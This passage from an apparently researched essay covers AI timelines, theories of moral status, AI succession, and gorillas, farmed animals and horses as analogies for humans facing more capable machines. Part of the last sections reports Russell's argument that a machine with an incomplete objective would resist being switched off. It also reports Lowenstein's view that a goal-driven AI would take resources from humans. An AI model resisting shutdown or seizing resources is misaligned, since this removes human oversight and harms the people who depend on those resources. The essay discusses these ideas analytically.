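At the fast end of the forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's Anthropic report puts full recursive self-improvement (Good's loop) less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months but said it had little confidence in this. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported.

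The slow end of the forecasts is decades later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the median expert forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey set a demanding standard for AGI, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed the experts before Astra came out, and has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

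Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Antikythera argues that general AI already exists, because a language model can attempt any task someone can describe, and that any later threshold is arbitrary. Forecasters who name 2027 may have a different kind of machine in mind from those who name 2050.

### A person, a worker or a society

Machines have already surpassed nearly everyone on some difficult tests. Replacing a worker is harder than passing a test in that jobs include vague instructions, awkward colleagues and problems nobody has written down, but easier in that the machine has to do only what someone pays for, as with the taxi driver. Matching a whole society is a different task from matching one person. Antikythera calls individual humans "only smart-ish" and humanity "collectively superintelligent", and few city dwellers could explain how a flush toilet works, let alone make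 one. AI models start with much of humanity's shared knowledge, but they have not shown that they can run the mines, chip factories and power grids they depend on.

The argument that AI's owners will stop needing people requires only that machines do the work the owners want done, including the work of guards and soldiers. No single machine has to be smarter than a person for that. Machines in charge would have to do much more before they could manage without humans, because keeping themselves supplied and repaired would take the work of a whole society. Until then, they would need people to work for them, willingly or not, as Butler expected.

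## Does moral worth depend on intelligence?

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant separated usefulness from moral worth by saying that some things have a price and others have a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by another thing of equal value, but nothing can replace something with dignity. Kant wrote that skill and hard work have a market price, and that wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price" because people enjoy them. He gave keeping a promise and helping others on principle as examples of what has dignity. The retired surgeon's skill had a price in this sense, since a machine could replace it.

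Kant therefore treats cleverness as something that has a price rather than dignity. He begins the book by warning that intelligence and wit may become "extremely bad and mischievous" (in an older translation, *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*) if the person who has them has a bad will. For Kant, dignity comes from autonomy, the ability to govern oneself by principles that could hold as laws for everyone. A man who needs money may want to borrow it with a promise he can't keep. Without being brilliant, he can ask whether everyone could act that way, see that nobody would then believe promises, and refuse for that reason. His dignity comes from being capable of morality, so he keeps it even if he makes the false promise.

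Kant attributes dignity to every rational being, not only humans, and he thinks a human must be judged on the same basis "even by the highest being". A more intelligent machine would therefore not change human dignity. But autonomy requires a mind that can understand a principle, and Kant calls beings without reason "things", which have worth only as means. Newborns, for example, cannot make or keep promises. In Kant's theory, quick thinkers do not outrank slow ones, but it is much less clear what protects people who cannot reason at all.

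### What gives a being moral worth

Philosophers usually call moral worth "moral status". *Moral Status* connects it with having interests. A dog has interests because things can go well or badly for it, which isn't true of a car, even if the owner minds when it gets dented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes full moral status as the highest degree, which brings very strong protection. In nearly all circumstances, nobody may kill a being that has it, even to save several others.

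Theories differ about where this status comes from. Kant's is one of several that require sophisticated mental capacities. Others of this kind require awareness of oneself over time, or the ability to care about something. A broader theory requires only sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. Some philosophers think it is enough to be a member of the human species, or to stand in a certain relationship to others, as a child does to its parents. Intelligence matters directly only in the theories that require sophisticated capacities. If sentience is what counts, a person's pain doesn't matter more because they are more intelligent.

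Most people believe that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities have full moral status and that pigs do not. Philosophers who use the argument from marginal cases ask what principle could justify this belief. For any mental capacity that supposedly raises humans above pigs, some humans have no more of it than a pig has. So either those humans have no higher status than pigs, or pigs have a higher status than people think, or full moral status does not come from that capacity. Jeremy Bentham noted in the eighteenth century that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby.

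Infants will acquire the capacities later, and some philosophers think this potential is enough for full moral status. Critics reply that the potential to qualify for a right doesn't give someone that right now, just as a potential US president has no right to command the army. The argument from potential also doesn't cover people whose severe and permanent impairments mean they will never acquire the capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* confines the debate to people who have never had self-consciousness or the ability to reason about what to do, and never will. It leaves open whether any actual person fits this description. Few philosophers doubt that people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities have full moral status.

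If an injury hurts a pig as much as it hurts a child, Peter Singer sees no reason to care less about the pig's pain. He compares discounting pain because of species to discounting it because of race. In medical research, scientists perform painful and often lethal experiments on primates to benefit humans. But they may enrol a cognitively disabled person in potentially harmful research only if it is likely to benefit that person, the risk is negligible, and a legal representative consents. These rules apply even if the person understands the study no better than a monkey would, and in that case a superior mind cannot justify the difference in treatment.

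Singer wrote mainly to improve the treatment of animals. He supports equal concern for pain, but he doesn't think all lives are equally valuable, because killing does more harm to a being with plans for its future. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), he proposes replacing the belief in the equal value of human life with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals. His position is consistent, but it is also why many disabled people and their families find his work threatening.

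Jeff McMahan reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Singer's utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. He thinks persons have a protection that a greater overall good does not normally override. For beings of lower status, the overall good, which includes their own good, determines how they may be treated. He argues that some humans very probably have this lower status, because a brain develops gradually before and after birth, and its development can stop at any stage.

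McMahan then asks what belonging to a species could add to moral worth. Biologists assign an animal to a species by its ancestry, its DNA or the partners it can breed with, none of which looks morally important. Suppose scientists gave some chimpanzees minds as sophisticated as ours, and these "Superchimps" came to outnumber the rest. If an individual's status came from what is normal for its species, the ordinary chimpanzees would rise in status without changing, an objection that defenders of the species theory cannot easily answer.

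Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose adult daughter Sesha has cerebral palsy and severe cognitive disabilities, argues that both men do not know enough about the people they describe. McMahan has written that severely cognitively disabled people are "almost entirely unresponsive to their environment and to other people". *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* criticises him and other philosophers for ignoring diagnostic criteria and using a layperson's terms. Kittay describes Sesha, who loves music, very differently. The Philosophical Salon's *How do we define what is human and what is not?* describes such examples as a way to show readers that they themselves find the dismissive attitude repugnant. Neurologists have also found that some mental capacities are hard to detect from behaviour or brain activity.

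Kittay's deeper disagreement is with the assumption that moral status must come from something inside the individual. In her view, being someone's child is enough. Nobody survives infancy without care. A mother who raises a disabled child does the same work as any other mother, and can ask others to recognise her child as they would want theirs recognised. This seems true to how people come to value one another. But moral status is supposed to give everyone, even a visitor from Mars, a reason to protect a being. The Martian shares no family or community with the child, so Kittay needs to explain why the relationship should matter to him. She also needs to explain why her argument does not extend to animals, since they are somebody's offspring too. In *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, Häyry (2016) argues that neither Kittay's theory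 nor McMahan's can support its conclusions on its own.

Two other philosophers, Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas, think we can be surer that all humans are morally equal than we can be of any argument to the contrary. That is a reasonable response to a clever argument with an awful conclusion, but people have been just as sure of beliefs that turned out to be prejudices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no existing theory fully justifies what most people believe about infants, disabled people and animals. Still, anyone confident that a severely disabled child has full moral status has already rejected the argument's second step, that human value, in the sense of moral worth, rests on intelligence.

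### Thresholds and degrees

Suppose moral status depends on a mental capacity that a test can measure. Ann scores 90, Ben scores 40 and a chimpanzee scores 35. On a scalar view, status rises with the score, so Ann has more than Ben. If the capacity were intelligence, clever people would have a stronger right not to be killed than others, which hardly anyone accepts. On a threshold view, everyone above a certain score has the same status. If the threshold were 38, Ann and Ben would be equals and the chimpanzee would rank below them.

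John Rawls used a circle to explain how people can be morally equal even though their abilities differ. Some points inside a circle are nearer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. He called being inside the circle a "range property". For people, the relevant range property is the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of one's own good. In his view, anyone who has this capacity to a minimum degree is entitled to equal justice, even if others have more of it.

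Richard Arneson objects that any such threshold looks arbitrary. Ben is five points from the chimpanzee and fifty from Ann, yet he counts as Ann's equal and the chimpanzee's superior. If the capacity matters so much that a few points can change a being's status, it seems strange that fifty more should make no difference. Arneson compares an ordinary adult with a being who makes only a few choices in its whole life, each between two or three simple options. The circle analogy does not help, because it doesn't explain why being inside the circle matters and distance from the centre does not. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a theory has to justify both which capacity it requires and how much of it.

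Ian Carter replied in 2011 that respect for persons requires a kind of restraint, which he calls "opacity respect". Once people have the minimum capacities, others should treat them as opaque and refuse to measure how far above the minimum they are. For example, an official at a polling station gives each voter one ballot paper without asking how well the voter understands economics, because asking would be insulting. The restraint is appropriate between a state and its citizens, but not in every relationship, since a doctor may have to examine a patient's mind closely.

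This gives the range property a moral purpose, which Rawls's circle lacks. But somebody still has to look inside people to see whether they reach the minimum, and Carter's argument does not cover those who fall below it. A critic can also object that a difference still exists when we refuse to measure it. Carter explains well why nobody should treat Ben as Ann's inferior, but it is less certain that he has shown they are equals.

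Shelly Kagan thinks moral status comes in degrees, and that the same amount of suffering matters more in a being with higher status. In practice, he thinks we should group beings into a few broad levels, with ordinary human adults all on the same level. This protects less intelligent adults from more intelligent ones, but mostly because finer distinctions would be impractical and dangerous. It offers less protection from a being whose superiority is too large to overlook.

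### A being as far above us as we are above dogs

Imagine a being, perhaps a machine, that exceeds humans in reasoning as far as humans exceed dogs. Its kind suffers from a disease, and an experiment that kills one healthy human would yield a cure. Human scientists have killed many dogs for similar reasons.

Kant would forbid the experiment. The human can still govern herself by principles, so she remains an end in herself and has dignity, while the being's extra cleverness has only relative worth. If the being is also autonomous, it has the same dignity. But if it pursues a fixed goal brilliantly and cannot ask whether the goal is right, it lacks the dignity that even a person of modest intelligence has.

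If moral worth depends on sentience, the being must give the woman's pain as much weight as an equal pain of its own. A utilitarian could still approve of the experiment if enough lives depended on it, but he might also approve of killing one human to save many. Intelligence matters only indirectly, because a being with far richer plans may lose more by dying than she would. If the machine feels nothing and has no other interests, nothing is at stake for it, so no cure could justify hurting her.

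The species theory protects her if the standard is belonging to a species whose normal members can reason, because humans meet that standard no matter who else exists. But the being could set a higher standard that excludes humans, as humans have excluded chimpanzees. Relationships protect her least, because the being is in the Martian's position. It might feel something for its makers or for people it had lived among, but a stranger would have no claim on it.

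On a scalar view, the being outranks her and its interests count for more in a conflict, but her status has not fallen. Wolves could suffer just as much after humans arrived, though human interests could now outweigh theirs. Having a lower status also doesn't mean having none. People who think dogs matter less than humans generally agree that it is wrong to torture a dog for fun, so a superior being that followed their example would owe us something, though it might not have to spare our lives.

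The woman and the being would be equals under a threshold view, unless there is a second threshold above us. Philosophers have debated this possibility mainly in connection with human enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to improve people's minds. Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement would create a higher moral status. He argues that someone who has crossed the threshold of personhood does not become more of a person by reasoning better, and that those who predict a higher status have trouble explaining what it would be. He worries more that enhanced people might wrongly regard others as inferiors, or organise the economy around abilities that others lack.

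Nicholas Agar replies that our failure to imagine a higher moral status is poor evidence against it, since a dog could not imagine what makes persons special either. Stones have no status, mice have some and persons have more, and he sees no reason why the series should end with humans. McMahan, who places persons above animals because of their minds, also takes seriously the idea that further mental differences could place other beings above persons. Agar concludes that we should not create such beings, because it might be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people to save them in an emergency, and ordinary people have good reason not to bring that about.

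Thomas Douglas agrees with Agar that Buchanan has not ruled out a higher status, but does not think this is enough to condemn enhancement. He argues that ordinary humans might lose some of their immunity to permissible harm, but the new beings would have a great deal of it, so the overall distribution need not be worse than before. That may be right from an impartial standpoint, but those who lost immunity would reasonably ask why they should accept the change.

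### Minds that benefit more

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish "super-patients", whose moral status would exceed ours, from "super-beneficiaries", who would get much more well-being than we do from the same resources. Super-beneficiaries would pose a problem even if no being had a higher moral status than humans. The idea of super-beneficiaries comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from everyone's sacrifices that utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything.

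A digital mind could be such a creature in several ways, if it could have experiences at all. It might think thousands of times faster than a human and so live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Its designers might leave out boredom and let it feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. It might also need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, for a total of 120 months of digital life.

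A simple utilitarian would conclude that humans should hand over everything and let themselves die out once they are no longer useful to the digital minds. Most moral theories reject this, but Shulman and Bostrom show that ordinary ideas of fairness could also harm humans. If a government paid everyone an equal basic income, including digital minds that could copy themselves in minutes, the digital minds would multiply until each share was too small to feed a human. Equal voting rights would also give them control of the government.

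*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humanity: by being more numerous, and by each mattering more than a human. A billion copies of an ordinary mind could outweigh humanity even if none of them mattered more than any one human. This correction is fair, and it also shows that the problem has little to do with intelligence. An unintelligent but blissful program could be a super-beneficiary, while a brilliant one that felt nothing would not be, unless something other than feeling can make a life go well.

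Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it nearly as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that a ten-thousandth of its wealth would far exceed what people have today. The arrangement would be hard to sustain, since digital minds would outnumber humans and be much faster than them. It also assumes that the total wealth would be astronomical.

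### Those who would welcome successors

Some people in AI think humanity should look forward to its replacement. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in the 1980s. He later wrote that we should give them every advantage and retire when we have nothing left to contribute. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, has revived this idea under the name "AI succession".

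In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons to think succession is inevitable: no authority speaks for humanity as a whole and could stop it, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could choose to take pride in the new minds as their offspring rather than view them with horror as strangers.

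Even if all four reasons are sound, they only support the prediction that succession will happen, and a predictable event can still be terrible. Anyone who welcomes succession must also believe that the successors' existence would be good. It might not be. Bostrom has described a civilisation of advanced machines with nobody there to enjoy it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Intelligence alone does not rule this out, since it does not require consciousness. The comparison with offspring is also limited, because parents who are proud of their children do not usually agree to die early for them, and they cannot agree to it on behalf of other people.

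Moravec's condition for retiring, that we have nothing left to contribute, is about usefulness, not moral worth.

In an essay published in 2006, Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful thought, that the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought that a human who sided with them would have misunderstood ethics, which is a human practice and does not require us to judge ourselves from a viewpoint outside humanity. He thought it would be reasonable to ask such a person whose side he was on. Elon Musk has said that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" in an argument about much the same question.

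Loyalty to one's own kind also has an ugly history, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over equally deserving digital minds would resemble racial supremacy. They also note that loyalty to one's own community might protect a nearby AI system better than a distant human stranger. Williams's argument is strongest as a defence against extinction, and it would be much harder to use to justify cruelty to a machine that could suffer.

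### Intelligence as a claim to rule

People have ranked one another by intelligence, and drawn conclusions about who should obey whom, for more than two thousand years. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces the practice to Greece. Plato proposed that philosophers should rule because of their intellectual gifts, which was a radical idea at the time. Aristotle used a similar idea to defend slavery and men's rule over women, which already existed, though slave owners had not gained their power by reasoning better than their slaves. He held that a man who lacked reason was a slave by nature, that men had more reason than women, and that both slaves and women were better off under a master.

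For much of the next two thousand years, according to Cave, Europeans gave more weight to piety, and kings claimed their thrones by birth or divine right. Intelligence became politically important again in the seventeenth century, because republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with people of talent and colonisers wanted to justify taking other people's land. The Victorian clergyman Frederic Farrar excused even the extermination of peoples who, he claimed, had added nothing to the world's knowledge. Thomas Jefferson denied that greater intelligence gave anyone rights over others, even though he owned slaves and had published his suspicion that black people were less intelligent. In 1809 he wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of anyone else's person or property.

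Scientists then tried to quantify this ranking. They measured skulls, but gave up when the results didn't fit the ranking. Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that mental ability ran in families and determined success, and he later coined the word "eugenics" for a programme of breeding better humans. In 1905 Alfred Binet devised a test to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help, but American psychologists treated it as a measure of innate worth. Lewis Terman, who published a revised version in 1916, feared the "unusually prolific breeding" of people he considered inferior.

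During the First World War, 1.75 million US Army recruits took intelligence tests. Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to rank people by race, with "Nordic" people at the top and black Americans at the bottom. His work encouraged segregation and helped bring strict limits on immigration, which kept out many eastern European Jews as the Nazis were rising to power. Brigham later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless. In Germany, eugenics led the state to kill disabled people.

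Cave argues that "intelligence" is a word of praise as well as a description, and that this affects how people think about AI. People who believe the clever have a right to rule will naturally expect a cleverer machine to claim the same right. He thinks this helps explain why affluent white men have been so prominent among those who fear superintelligence. Their position has long rested on a claim to superior intellect, so they must either defer to a cleverer machine or give up the claim. Cave takes no position on the science of intelligence testing.

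This is probably partly true, but it cannot show whether the fear is justified. Gorillas have no theory about the rights of the intelligent, and their survival still depends on human decisions. Cave's history does undermine the assumption that domination follows directly from intelligence. The people whom Farrar and Brigham ranked lowest had lost their land or freedom by force, not because of a test score, and the ranking helped those who had taken these things feel entitled to them.

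## How have humans treated animals they outcompeted, used or stopped needing?

Humans have dominated other animals for thousands of years, and how they have treated them is the closest available evidence of how much more capable beings treat less capable ones. People never needed gorillas, but they wanted the land gorillas live on. People still need chickens, pigs and cattle. They relied on horses for nearly 6,000 years, then stopped within about 40 years.

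### Gorillas

The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a page about Nick Bostrom's book of that name, attributes human dominance to cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. The fate of gorillas therefore depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the page argues that the fate of humans would depend on machines in the same way if machines came to surpass humans in general intelligence.

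Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow", Stuart Russell writes in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes. He uses "the gorilla problem" to mean the question of whether humans could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

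Both men claim that the weaker party depends on the stronger one, but neither says the stronger one will be cruel. Dependence can be safe, as it usually is for a patient under anaesthetic, who relies completely on her surgeon. How worrying the gorilla analogy is depends on how gorillas have fared, which varies a great deal between forests.

Mountain gorillas nearly died out. In 1981, only 242 remained in the Virunga Mountains, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018), and the only other population lived in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest. A later census counted 604 in the Virungas. Virunga National Park's *Recent survey shows continued growth among the world's last remaining population* adds 459 from the Bwindi area, for a total of 1,063. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation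 efforts* (2026) reports that early results from a new census show a further increase.

Grauer's gorillas, their close relatives in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have declined by about 60 per cent in roughly 20 years, and fewer than 7,000 remain. These figures come from an assessment for the International Union for Conservation of Nature, summarised in Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). Nobody set out to eliminate the gorillas, but farms and mines have replaced their forest, hunters kill them for meat, and armed conflict makes it hard to protect them. Western gorillas, a separate and far more numerous species, are also declining.

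Mountain gorillas recovered because people protected them every day. Of the 604 in the Virungas, 418 belonged to groups that tolerate humans, so rangers could follow them. The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* attributes much of the growth to this monitoring and to veterinary care, including removing snares and treating respiratory diseases. It describes the total as less certain, because the Bwindi count had not yet been peer reviewed. Senckenberg warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. Space also limits the gains, since the Bwindi forest is not growing along with its gorilla population, according to ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026).

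Mountain gorillas have also become useful because tourists pay to see them, and Uganda shares some of the money with nearby communities. A Ugandan wildlife official told Xinhua that this encourages residents to see gorillas as a source of income rather than a threat. The gorillas' recovery therefore partly fits the rule that the powerful treat others according to their usefulness. But tourists pay because they already care about gorillas, and an equally rare beetle would earn Uganda very little.

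Comparing the two gorilla populations is helpful because humans outmatch both in intelligence by the same margin. One has lost more than half its members while the other has grown by more than two-thirds since the 1980s. War, money and the determination of particular people can explain that difference, but the gap in intelligence can't. Bostrom and Russell are right that human decisions settle what happens to gorillas, but we can't predict from the analogy what a dominant party will decide.

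The comparison with gorillas may also overstate how much human brains mattered. Humans have had roughly their present brains for some 200,000 years, and gorillas apparently remained widespread for nearly all of that time. Their recent decline came with guns, mines, roads and many more people, which are products of cumulative culture. An intelligent machine would not have to wait as long for such technology, because it already exists.

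### Farmed animals

Some animals have become very numerous because they are useful to humans. In *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (2018), Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated how much carbon different groups of living things contain. Livestock, mostly cattle and pigs, held about 60 per cent of the carbon in mammals, and humans held 36 per cent. All wild mammals, from mice to whales, held the remaining 4 per cent. Domestic poultry outweighed wild birds by about three to one.

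People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A typical meat chicken reaches slaughter weight at about six weeks, though chickens can live for several years. Many meat chickens grow so fast that they have trouble walking. Many laying hens live in cages that give each bird less floor space than a sheet of typing paper. On many pig farms, pregnant sows spend weeks or months in stalls too narrow to turn around in.

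Conditions vary, and some cattle spend most of their lives on pasture. Laws can also restrain owners even when the animals can't demand anything, as when the European Union banned the barest hen cages in 2012. But the owner's self-interest gives animals little protection, because a farmer loses no money when his hens are miserable as long as they lay just as many eggs.

A species' usefulness to humans does not protect all its members. Chickens are among the most useful animals, yet hatcheries that produce laying hens kill several billion male chicks a year worldwide, within about a day of hatching. Males lay no eggs, and in these breeds they grow too slowly to be worth the cost of their feed.

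The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen argued that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because without that demand there would be almost no pigs. The reformer Henry Salt replied that an animal that never exists has no interests, so bringing it into existence does it no favour. Stephen's argument might work for a pig with a pleasant life, but it is much weaker for a sow in a stall, whose life may be worse than no life.

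Harari compares future humans to today's cows. The history of farmed animals suggests that people could be numerous but badly off if a dominant party still needed them, perhaps as workers or a source of data.

### Horses before the tractor

Horses show what can happen to animals when people stop needing them. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee revisit Leontief's comparison between horses and workers. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. An observer in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that new technology was good for horses.

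Canals could have put most cart horses out of work, because a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo in a boat as in a cart. But cheaper transport led people to ship far more, and horses towed the boats.

Railways were more of a threat, because locomotives didn't need horses at all. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, just before the railway opened, and three years later only one did. Yet the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, the historian Matthew Lowenstein explains that railways increased passenger and freight traffic so much that the extra short trips more than replaced the lost long ones. Coal that arrived by train, for example, still had to be carted by horse from the station to people's cellars.

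Some people predicted that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses obsolete. Lowenstein thinks they were right in the long run but underestimated how hard it would be to replace horses in everything they did.

Accounts often put the peak number of horses in America at 26 or 27 million. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the tractor that uses census and Department of Agriculture data, shows that this figure includes mules and covers only farms. Farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918. Another 3.45 million horses lived off farms in 1910 and 2.13 million in 1920, so the total at the peak was probably about 29 million. Bostrom, in a passage quoted on the website Afflictor, gives 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. The later number is probably too low, since the United States still had close to 3 million horses and mules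 in 1960.

### Why the tractor was different

City horses disappeared first. By 1925, only 380,000 horses remained outside farms, after cars and trucks had taken over the short trips that railways had created.

Farm horses lasted longer because early petrol tractors could do only some of their work. These machines, which Olmstead and Rhode describe as behemoths, could plough a field or drive a threshing machine with a belt, but they could not cultivate a field where crops were already growing. A farmer who bought one usually kept his horses for the other jobs.

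Tractors then took over those jobs one at a time. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor, able to work between rows of growing crops, and among the first that could power a towed machine. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, let tractors haul loads between fields and along roads. General-purpose models made up 38 per cent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 per cent by 1940. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses.

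Counting farms would have given little warning that tractors were replacing horses and mules. In 1940, 53 per cent of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5 per cent had a tractor and no animals. But tractors already supplied nearly two-thirds of the pulling power on farms. Old horses could compete with new tractors for a while because horse prices had fallen by more than half between 1915 and 1925 and feed had become cheaper.

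The railway had replaced horses at one task but created more work at others that only horses could do. Once trucks and tractors could do nearly everything a horse did, a growing economy needed more of them rather than more horses. Whether a new machine reduces the need for the old kind of worker therefore depends on whether it creates work that only that kind of worker can do.

### How the horse population shrank

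Bostrom, as quoted by Afflictor, writes that many obsolete horses went to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food, bone meal, leather and glue. Many did, but at first they were the exception. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government study which found that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940. Federally inspected meat plants slaughtered 19,000 of them, or 6 per cent, though other slaughterhouses may have killed more. The inspected share rose in the late 1940s and early 1950s but never reached half. Many farmers were attached to their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor.

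The population fell mainly because breeders stopped replacing the horses that died. When grown horses sold for less than they cost to raise, a farmer who wanted one did better to buy it than to raise a colt. Olmstead and Rhode use the term "Dobbin's q" for the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising a colt to that age. They estimate that a permanent 10 per cent fall in this ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9 per cent.

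By the mid-1920s, six major breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered breeding males as they'd had ten years earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half the 1.3 million colts a year that farmers needed to maintain their stock. The average age of horses and mules on farms rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than twelve and a half in 1935.

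A farm horse alive in 1925 may therefore have had a fairly good old age, with a tractor doing the heaviest work. The number of such horses still fell by almost 90 per cent. Population figures alone don't distinguish between killing horses, which harms them, and not breeding them, which by Salt's reasoning harms no horse.

The land that fed horses was too valuable for people's affection to save most of them. Horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres in 1915, but by 1960 they needed only 5 million. The horses' former pasture went mostly to dairy cows and beef cattle, which people still needed. Lowenstein points out that people are fond of horses, but not fond enough to set aside that much land for them permanently. He expects an AI with its own goals to face similar incentives to take resources from humans, even if it bears them no ill will.

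Horse numbers later recovered somewhat. A government survey in 1999 counted 5.3 million horses and other equines, nearly all of them kept for recreation. *The Decline and Fall of the Horse*, a business history paper, says in its abstract that horses became a luxury for enthusiasts once they were no longer needed for ploughing. Much of the work left for them, such as racing and riding lessons, requires a horse. A child's pony probably has an easier life than a horse that pulled an omnibus. If so, losing their old usefulness left far fewer horses but made life better for those that remained. Usefulness had the opposite effect on chickens, whose numbers grew while their lives got worse.

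The gentler part of the horses' decline would be hard to repeat with people. Owners decided how many horses were born, and the population shrank over about 40 years, longer than most horses live. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and they often live to 80. If employers stopped needing most workers within a decade, nearly all those workers would still be alive at its end, and many would need an income for another 50 years.

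### How people differ from gorillas and horses

Gorillas did not design humans and could not choose what humans would want, whereas AI developers can try to build machines that care about people. Bostrom accepts that this is an advantage, since "we get to make the first move", as the Oxford Martin School quotes him. For now, AI systems are in a position like that of horses, because companies train more of the kind they find useful and retire the rest.

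Russell doubts that this advantage is enough. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective, but he argues that nobody can write down everything people care about. A very capable machine with an incomplete objective could harm people, and could understand that it was doing so without treating this as a reason to stop. It would also try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could not achieve its objective while off. Greater intelligence would not correct the objective, just as a better self-driving car still goes to whatever address it is given. Making the first move, a chance gorillas never had, therefore helps humans only if the designers make it well.

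The objection is much weaker when the worry is about the people who own AI. Most workers have no more influence over the design of AI systems than plough horses had over the design of the Farmall tractor. An AI system that does exactly what its designers intend protects its owners, but it protects everyone else only if the owners want it to.

Another objection is that animals cannot bargain, own property, vote or rebel. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that these differences would become critical if machines made most human labour unnecessary. People whose labour has lost its value can still live on capital, and citizens can vote to share capital more widely. Alaska already has a similar arrangement, a fund for part of the state's oil revenue that voters approved by two to one and that paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. If voting failed, people could revolt, whereas horses accepted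 their economic irrelevance with "not a murmur of protest". Even creatures that nobody needs or likes can survive by being hard to get rid of, as city rats do, and people would be much harder to get rid of than rats.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee do not expect human labour to disappear soon, mainly because people want some things only from other people, such as sport, theatre and good teaching. Humans might keep those jobs much as horses are still used for racing, though Brynjolfsson and McAfee admit there may not be enough of this work for everyone.

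These differences between people and horses are real, but some could shrink as people became less necessary. Ownership is already very unequal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, and an estimate that the richest 1 per cent held 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014. A vote restrains the powerful only while they, and the soldiers they command, respect the result. Harari would add that people who are no longer needed have less power to insist on that. People who want a share of the machines would do better to vote for it while employers and governments still need them.

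The difference also depends on who is in charge. A human owner who controlled every machine would still have grown up among people. Most people care more about other humans than about horses, and yet many farmers kept an old mare after buying a tractor. Machines in charge might not share that attachment, and they would need a reason to honour a share certificate or an election result.

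## Could human labour become worth less than it costs to live?

Wassily Leontief, the economist who compared workers with horses, liked to use telephone exchanges as his first example. In the late 1940s it took several thousand operators to connect a million long-distance calls. Thirty years later a few dozen could do it with automatic switchboards. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), Leontief expected computers to displace office workers in the same way, starting with simple mental tasks and moving on to harder ones. In 1982 he wrote that human labour would probably lose its long-held place as the main factor of production (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

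He made the comparison with horses most fully in a 1983 chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that engines had replaced human muscle for 200 years, but each new machine needed somebody to guide it, so employers wanted more workers and paid them better. Computers could take over the guiding, so a worker who follows specific instructions could in principle lose his job to a machine. Nothing guaranteed that another industry would employ him, just as no other industry had found a use for the horses.

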